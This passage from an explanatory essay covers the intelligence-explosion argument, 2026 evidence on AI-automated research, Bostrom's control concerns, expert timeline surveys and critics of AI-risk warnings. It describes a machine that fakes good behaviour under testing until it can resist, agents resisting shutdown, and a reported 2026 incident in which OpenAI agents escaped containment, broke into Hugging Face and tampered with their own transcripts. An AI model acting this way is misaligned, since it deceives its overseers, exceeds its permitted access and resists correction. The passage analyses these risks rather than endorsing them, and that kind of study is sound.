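| k/I (falling) | 2 | 20 | None: growth is unbounded at 2 years |

After one year the three machines are still fairly close together, so it would be hard to tell from early measurements which curve a machine was following.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the same family of equations and treats their prediction of infinite intelligence as a sign that the model must fail before that point. The curve could still describe a short period in which capability rises enormously. Ord also shows that large improvements alone don't produce runaway growth. The delay between one improvement and the next one it makes possible, which he calls the generation time, must also shrink towards zero. If it can't, growth can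 be faster than exponential but can't become infinite at any finite date.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, disputed this step in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). In most fields the easy discoveries come first, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. If each generation of machines gains only half as much as the one before, the machines can keep improving forever and still stay below a fixed limit. For example, with gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a machine that starts at 1 never reaches 2.

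Walsh is right that Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, but Walsh's example assumes more than diminishing returns. Recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence, or even to its square, slows progress without stopping it. Progress hits a ceiling only if recalcitrance rises without limit as the machine approaches some particular level of intelligence, and Walsh gives no reason to think that this level is near human intelligence. Slow growth also doesn't remove the danger by itself. The machine in the second row of the table still ends up far ahead of its makers, though they have much longer to notice and correct mistakes.

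A weakness of Bostrom's relation is that it is almost a definition. If progress is slow despite a lot of effort, recalcitrance was high by definition, so no one can use the relation to predict progress without estimating recalcitrance in advance. Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low around the human level, partly because a program that could read would be able to absorb a large amount of existing human knowledge. This is plausible, but he had no measurements to support it.

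Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in a 2014 review of the book that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit and assumes that power grows with it. People who are very good at mathematics are not always good at persuading others, and no amount of thought makes a slow experiment finish sooner. Bostrom does distinguish minds that are faster or more numerous than ours from minds that think better. He could reply that an explosion needs only one ability, skill at AI research, and that a machine with enough of it could build whatever other abilities it lacked. That reply supports the second step of the argument better than the third, because a machine skilled at AI research may use that skill to improve little else.

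### What researchers found in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the programming at the companies that make them, so researchers could start to measure the feedback that Good had only imagined. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reported that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warned that part of this rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, rather than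 from more capable models.

Doing tasks is also different from having ideas. The researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea in it. Some of them said they had developed ideas for the model's November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. Others in the company complained that the agents lack taste in research and produce "AI slop".

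METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the total effect at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic's models improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned the study and blacked out the evidence that METR found most useful, in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't check the figure, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

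Even a real speed-up of this size need not grow by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra researchers or computing power. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The efficiency of AI training methods and the research effort have both lately grown about threefold each year, so the paper assumes that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The feedback sustains itself if those points make AI useful enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15%.

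Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point, compounded. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, and on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026. They think the engineers were very probably overestimating, which would make the true figure lower. They conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

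That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average, and the early models in the period seem to have helped very little. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent rate was 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain over those eight points was only twofold, the rate was again 9%. The result depends on a survey in which people judged their own productivity.

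The same month, 22 researchers published a more worried assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group included Hinton, who had helped to build AlexNet; his fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark; and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the Asilomar study. The researchers asked what would happen once AI could do all AI research. Their calculation uses a number, r, that compares the growth in research labour with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

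Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages behind these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be falling, though less steeply than k/I. But the estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the range of likely values extends below 1. They also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more and better chips.

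Computing power could be the main obstacle, because researchers need it to test new methods. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether they must. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which is the kind of delay Ord has in mind. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) see bottlenecks as less of an obstacle. In their simulation, which uses a simple model fitted to recent trends, growth runs away within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other fields.

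Most of these calculations count workers rather than measure intelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Many fast researchers do not necessarily amount to a superintelligence, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, insisted on separating an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Vinge had made the point by asking whether a dog's mind, running at enormous speed, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Cunningham and colleagues raise a related possibility that fits Davis's objection. AI could become extremely good at tasks with quick, clear measures of success, such as making training more efficient, while its wider abilities lag behind.

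Both groups agreed that the threshold had not been reached by September 2026, but this is one finding, since Chan and colleagues relied on the other group's calculation. Wen (2026) provides separate support in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of published experiments that found systems that retain useful changes and sometimes get better at improving themselves, but none that reliably accelerate. Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 2026 evidence therefore only partly answers Walsh, since diminishing returns are real but nobody has shown that they are strong enough to stop the process.

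### Why a capable machine might be hard to control

A very intelligent machine is dangerous only if it does things that people don't want. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and this skill doesn't determine the goal. A very intelligent machine therefore wouldn't necessarily treat people decently. In his best-known example, a superintelligence has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It could understand why people find this stupid and still have no reason to stop.

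The thesis is only that such a machine is possible. To show that one is likely, Bostrom also has to show that good goals are hard to install, and he supports this claim with examples of instructions that go wrong. A machine instructed to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. It might well know that its programmers meant something else, but its goal would still be to produce smiles.

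Davis found this much too pessimistic. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine not to do anything they would have seriously disapproved of. A superintelligence could learn their views from their biographies, and it couldn't manipulate those views because the people are dead. The proposal has the advantage of using the machine's intelligence to fill in what the programmers can't spell out. The usual reply is that an instruction only works on a machine that already aims to follow instructions as people intend them, and building such a machine was the original problem.

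Later events partly support each side. Language models can now sensibly explain what a historical figure would have objected to, so getting machines to understand human values has turned out to be easier than many people feared. The models are less reliable at acting on that understanding. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

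Bostrom next claims that very different goals give machines reasons to behave in the same ways. Whether a machine is built to make paperclips or cure cancer, it will usually do better if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has more money, computing power and materials. Bostrom developed this idea, which he calls instrumental convergence, from earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. On this account, a machine could harm people without hating them, because they might be in its way or using something it needs.

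The philosopher John Searle rejected this whole argument in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book for *The New York Review of Books*. He argued that a computer manipulates symbols according to their form, without understanding anything, and has no desires that could lead it to turn on us. In his view, people who worry that it might are mistaking a simulation of a mind for a mind.

Searle may be right that computers have no desires, but a system's actions can be dangerous without them. The Atari network had no desire to win at Breakout, yet it reliably chose moves that raised the score. A better objection is that choosing good moves in a game is very different from making plans in the world. A chess program doesn't resist being switched off, because it can only choose moves on a board. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that make long-term plans and can take account of the people who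 run them in those plans. People may build such systems, since there is a strong commercial reason to make machines that can carry out long projects without help.

Bostrom argued that a dangerous system could pass even if developers tested it while it was weak and released it only if it behaved well. Suppose that a machine has goals its makers would object to and understands that they would change or destroy it if they knew. Its best plan is to cooperate while it is weak, and it has a reason to act against them only once they can't stop it, a switch Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A harmless machine and a patient, dangerous one would therefore behave alike in tests, so good results would be little evidence of safety.

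This step is the most troubling and the hardest to test. If good behaviour doesn't count against the worry, no outside observation could reassure anyone. But the step requires the machine to know that it is being observed, keep its aims stable for a long time and make no mistakes, all before it is strong. Weaker machines would presumably attempt the same thing badly, and people would catch some of them.

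One incident from 2026 looks more like that. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues cite the case as an example of agents getting round containment, and add that the agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. The agents acted before they were strong, and investigators could reconstruct what they had done, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to catch such behaviour early. The incident is also evidence against Searle's confidence that machines without desires can't turn against human interests.

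This matters more as AI does more of the research. Chan and colleagues point out that people who do less of the work themselves will have fewer chances to spot a fault and may lose the expertise to recognise one. A system with the wrong goals could also pass them on to successors it helps build. Anthropic has a commercial interest in automating research, but its *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

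## How experts' dates for human-level AI were collected, and how far they can be trusted

While Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked roughly 550 people, most of them AI researchers, when they expected machines to match people at work. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of this happening by 2040. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results.

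Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a system that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because they feared it would bias the answers. Respondents named the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine existed, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most professions" was ambiguous, since it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

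They put the questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The dates in the table are medians.

| Group | Asked | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI: participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
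| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The well-known combined median of 2040 is also the AGI group's own median, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The median of the four group medians is 2049. People at the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers, far more than their share of the field, and they had come because they thought AI research should aim at general intelligence. AI Impacts' otherwise careful *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* repeats the combined dates in the row for the most-cited authors, which makes that group look ten years more optimistic than it was.

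Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. This did not bias every answer in the same direction, because the philosophy conference had attracted many sceptics. But some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, called the questionnaire biased and wrote, "It shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI." If other people who found the question misguided also stayed away, the median dates would be too early.

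To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them for answers. Three replied, too few to rule out a bias. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median, while the one from the philosophy conference expected it later than that group's median. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance, so the 2075 median for the 90% chance would be later if it included them.

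Even with these faults, the survey is good evidence against both the view that AGI was imminent and the view that it was centuries away. All four groups gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within about ten years and an even chance within roughly 27 to 37 years. The median expert therefore thought Musk's "10 years at most" was unlikely but possible, and also disagreed with anyone who was sure AGI was centuries away.

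The respondents were much less certain about how human-level AI would be achieved. Müller and Bostrom had first asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Cognitive science came top with 48%, and neural networks got 40%, although AlexNet had just won the ImageNet contest. A third of respondents ticked methods that nobody yet knew, and a date that depends on an undiscovered method is hard to defend as more than a guess.

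### Superintelligence and bad outcomes

Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years, of high-level machine intelligence existing. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Most respondents therefore doubted that Good's intelligence explosion would be sudden, but thought superintelligence would probably follow within thirty years. The median for thirty years was 50% among the most-cited authors and 90% in the AGI group.

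Respondents gave, on average, a 52% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be good or extremely good, 17% that it would be neutral, and 31% that it would be bad or extremely bad. The last figure included an 18% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. The average for that outcome was 24% in the AGI group, 18% in the philosophy group, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. A few very worried people can raise these means a lot. The most-cited authors were much less worried than the overall figure suggests, though 8% is still a high probability for a disaster of that size.

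### Is AI always twenty years away?

Müller and Bostrom did not expect the dates to be reliable. They noted that people tend to predict that AI is about 25 years away, whenever they make the prediction. The evidence came mainly from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala. It used 257 predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected from publications since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and calculated how many years ahead it was. The most common gap was 15 to 25 years. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

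The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, people working on AGI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The original claim still circulates, sometimes in a stronger form. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites 2012 research, apparently this paper, for the view that experts' long-range predictions were no more accurate than the public's. The mistaken finding was about whether the two groups' dates were similar, not how accurate they were.

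The error doesn't affect the clustering, but the clustering has another weakness. The collection contains predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to write an article about it. A poll avoids part of this problem by choosing the people first. Müller and Bostrom describe one from about 1972, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than 50 years, and almost nobody said ten or less. (Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.)

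At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts have always said human-level AI is twenty years away. That reputation comes more from optimistic forecasts that some of the field's founders published in the 1950s and 1960s.

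### The later surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition. It asks a separate random group about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

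Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how they combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three pairs, which gives the probability that the machine exists by year t, and then average the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

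They report the year when F(t) reaches 50%. This method uses each person's uncertainty as well as their middle date, so its result can differ somewhat from a simple median.

AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's main dates.

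The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned a standing panel of experts in April and May 2026 and put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. It published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In October the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

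| Survey | What the machine must do | Sample | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 170 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task / every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 352 | 2061 / 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same | 738 | 2060 / 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same | 2,778 | 2047 / 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Same | 1,580 | 2042 / 2098 |
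| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel; superforecasters | 2050; 2047 (if it happens before 2100) |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 103 | Three to five years away |

A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person could exist long before one that beats everyone at everything, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 between the first two rows does not show that researchers became more pessimistic. The Cybernews poll has one of the easier definitions and by far the earliest date, and 22% of its respondents said that AGI already existed. The poll is also small, and Playtech doesn't report how Cybernews chose the researchers.

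### Why the dates moved

Only the four AI Impacts surveys are similar enough to show a trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months.

The simplest explanation for the shift to earlier dates is that researchers changed their minds when they saw ChatGPT, released in November 2022, handle many kinds of task. A change in the sample is a less likely cause. AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. Grace and colleagues point out that the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus moved in the same direction, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

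But the same researchers changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. The two results are consistent, because tasks already expected within a decade had less room to move. Still, the difference suggests that some of the 13-year change reflected a general shift in mood rather than a new estimate of the remaining work.

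The trend also counts against the idea that human-level AI is always the same distance away. Researchers expected a wait of 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 18 at the end of 2024. If they had kept naming the same comfortable distance, the expected date would have moved later with each survey.

### How wording moves a date by decades

If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, because occupations consist of tasks. Yet in 2023 researchers expected all occupations to be automated 69 years later than all tasks, and in 2024 they expected a gap of 56 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people answering about occupations first had to consider surgeons, lorry drivers and two other jobs, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. It is easier to imagine obstacles to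 automating a surgeon's job than to automating "tasks".

An even smaller change in wording also matters. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group put it 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. The reported date of 2047 combines the two answers. Grace and colleagues cite a far larger effect in another team's experiment, where college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events.

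These effects make any single date untrustworthy, but they distort the trend less because AI Impacts kept both wordings in every survey. Among the respondents who named years, taken alone, the date also moved significantly closer. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner after 2022, but much weaker evidence that they expect it in 2042.

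The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 shows that differences in definition explain little of the difference between the surveys' dates. Its panel could ignore most physical work, so its date should be earlier than AI Impacts' date for every task, but it is eight years later. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving would be later.

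To settle vague questions, the Forecasting Research Institute also asks experts to predict what share of the panel will later agree that something has happened. In the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, critics noted that it had reported one such answer as an ordinary probability, and the institute corrected its report. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI was closest to a "rapid progress" scenario. That is not a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert can expect 23% of colleagues to choose that scenario while being nearly certain that they will be wrong.

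### Who answers, and how well they have done

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 survey did not answer, compared with 85% in 2023. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the project paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in it. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so their underrepresentation probably made the estimated date slightly too late.

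Grace is defending her own work, but this evidence makes a large bias towards early dates unlikely. The more serious problem is that a survey of published authors tends to miss staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. They know most about the newest systems, although they also have commercial reasons to be optimistic.

Nobody can yet check the long-range dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022. It had not arrived by then, which was 90% likely if the estimate was right. Shorter-range forecasts provide some evidence, but it is mixed. Researchers later pushed back their dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, so they had probably been too optimistic about many of them. They also gave later dates for automating lorry drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier one for AI researchers.

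More recently, experts have tended to be too cautious. In one round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the round closed, the institute concluded from newer results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

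The public expected even slower progress than the experts. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. The superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their forecasting records rather than their knowledge of AI, said 2028.

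## What AI researchers said against the warnings

From the autumn of 2014, several prominent AI researchers responded to the warnings in interviews, blog posts and, later, official reports. Some thought that AGI was very far away, and some that the methods of the day could not lead to it. Others expected exaggeration to damage the field, or thought that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

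A critic who shows that AGI is fifty years away refutes Musk's prediction of "10 years at most." Hawking gave no date, so this refutes his warning only if fifty years is too far off for preparing now to be useful. Few critics argued that highly capable machines are impossible or that people would keep control of them, which are the only direct answers to the warnings.

### AGI is a long way off

Rodney Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, and then founded Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots. In November 2014 he published an essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), arguing that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

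Brooks compared existing robots with what a malevolent machine would need. A Roomba finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids stairs and circles over a patch of floor when it detects the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it treats a person like any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist, whereas even a sheep recognises people as a special category. He argued that a machine that set out to harm people would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought each of these was harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after more than a century of flight. Faster computers had helped, but the main advance was mathematical work on how wings stall, and he saw no reason why computing power alone should produce intelligence. He wrote that, with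 spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

This is a strong case against Musk's five-year timeframe, but it gives little support to Brooks's own estimate of a few hundred years. Brooks cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions, including its mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If that is so, his estimate is a guess too, and he admitted in the same essay that the time scale was "a completely open question". The next month, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) pointed out that the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey expected human-level AI this century, much sooner than Brooks did.

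The most repeated remark came from Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview from early 2015, excerpted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem hundreds of years from now, after people had settled the planet. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post about "unfriendly AI" (UFAI), quotes more of the interview, including his explanation that it is "just not productive to work on that right now". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he was still using the comparison a year later, when he granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about.

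Ng was saying both that the danger is distant and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. The second claim is relevant to the warnings, because Hawking and his co-authors had mainly asked for research.

Stuart Russell, the AI specialist among those co-authors, later answered Ng and other critics one by one in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (Russell, 2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because we can't know in advance how long it would take. He also rejected the comparison with Mars. Companies were already spending huge sums to make AI more capable, so he thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

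Russell is right that the distance of AGI doesn't by itself determine when to start safety research. His asteroid example favours his case, though, because asteroids follow known laws and engineers could design a defence decades ahead. In 2015 nobody knew how an AGI would work, so Ng could reasonably suspect that most early safety research would address the wrong kind of machine. Their underlying disagreement is about whether lessons from present systems apply to later ones, and analogies with planets and asteroids can't settle that.

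In an interview with Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, Michael Jordan, a leading authority on machine learning and a colleague of Russell's at Berkeley, said it would take "decades or even hundreds of years" to understand the deep principles of the brain. This wasn't a forecast for AGI, and it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive unless a machine has to copy a brain. Jordan pointed out that backpropagation had been very successful although the brain pretty clearly doesn't do anything like it. When Gomes asked him about the singularity, a common name for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would cause, Jordan called it partly philosophy and partly literature, and said it gave him no ideas for algorithms. An engineer may well ignore the singularity for that reason, but it doesn't make the claims about it false.

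### Current methods lack something essential

The critics had a stronger case when they described what AI systems could not do. A neural network could pick out pictures of cats, Brooks wrote, but it had no idea what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It had no goals, and it couldn't explain how it knew something or work out what would follow if that were false. Researchers had known for decades about the symbol grounding problem, how to connect the symbols inside a machine with the things they stand for, but in Brooks's view they had made little progress on it. The Cyc project had collected millions of hand-written logical sentences about everyday life but had not produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

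Jordan gave examples from vision and language. Programs could identify the object in a picture, but they couldn't answer a question such as "What if I sit down on that?" Google's search engine couldn't handle a request for the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river, partly because it handled the word "not" badly. Ng's best example was translation. Programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese texts in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. He inferred that people must learn in a very different way. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he described AI as still very limited despite its tremendous progress.

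Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had argued in *The New Yorker* in November 2012, soon after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, that neural networks with many layers had no obvious way to draw logical inferences or represent cause and effect, and would have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling". He compared them to a better ladder, which doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

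A year later, in the same magazine, Marcus discussed Barrat's *Our Final Invention* and wrote that machines would probably be smarter than people at nearly everything before the end of the century, and that the risk deserved serious thought. This is compatible with his earlier article, because if today's methods can't produce AGI, finding better ones will take time but won't make AGI any easier to control.

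Other specialists were more impressed by recent progress. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued in slides from about the same time, *Intelligence Explosion*, that machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of research. Earlier researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptions. Selman thought those methods could now work on the real world, and that systems were starting to solve the grounding problem, which Brooks considered stuck. But he also listed common sense among the unknowns. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that "it" means the table, but nobody knew how to give a program the understanding to work that out.

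Some critics also answered the warnings directly, arguing that machines would have no motive to resist us. Russell quotes Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, as saying that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation and no jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". He also quotes Brooks, who thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society for its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing.

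Russell answered both with Bostrom's arguments that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown and that a machine can understand people's objections without caring about them. He is persuasive about machines that pursue a fixed objective over a long period. LeCun could reply that engineers don't have to build such machines, and Russell would partly agree, since he proposes that they stop. If LeCun is right that drives such as resisting shutdown won't appear by accident, it hardly matters when AGI comes.

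### Exaggeration harms the field

LeCun had made a separate complaint in late 2013, before Hawking's and Musk's warnings. After a start-up made large claims for its software, he wrote online that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Each time, he said, people had promised too much, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and a backlash followed when they couldn't deliver.

Jordan expected another winter, this time in the analysis of very large collections of data. A database that records many facts about each person allows an enormous number of possible combinations, and some of them will seem to predict heart attacks by chance. If an analyst tests 1,000 worthless combinations and accepts any result that would occur by chance one time in twenty, about 50 will look like discoveries. Jordan thought that companies selling such results without estimating their errors would make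 some disastrous decisions, and that within two to five years there would be a "big-data winter" in which even good projects had trouble finding money.

The magazine's headline then misrepresented Jordan's views, much as he had accused the media of misrepresenting AI. He replied with a blog post, *Big Data, Hype, the Media and Other Provocative Words to Put in a Title*. Bob (2014), writing on a Columbia University statistics blog, compared the post with another academic's protest at a newspaper article. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014) quotes the post's main correction, that Jordan regarded big data as "a transformative topic" and not a delusion.

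LeCun and Jordan were both criticising people who promise products. Someone who warns that AI may become dangerous is not promising investors anything by next year, although the warning does suggest that the technology is powerful and may make it easier to sell. The criticism therefore fits Musk's five-year figure, which could embarrass the field if nothing happened, better than it fits Hawking's undated sentence. It does not bear on whether the danger is real, because a true warning can still hurt a field's funding.

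### The charge of distraction

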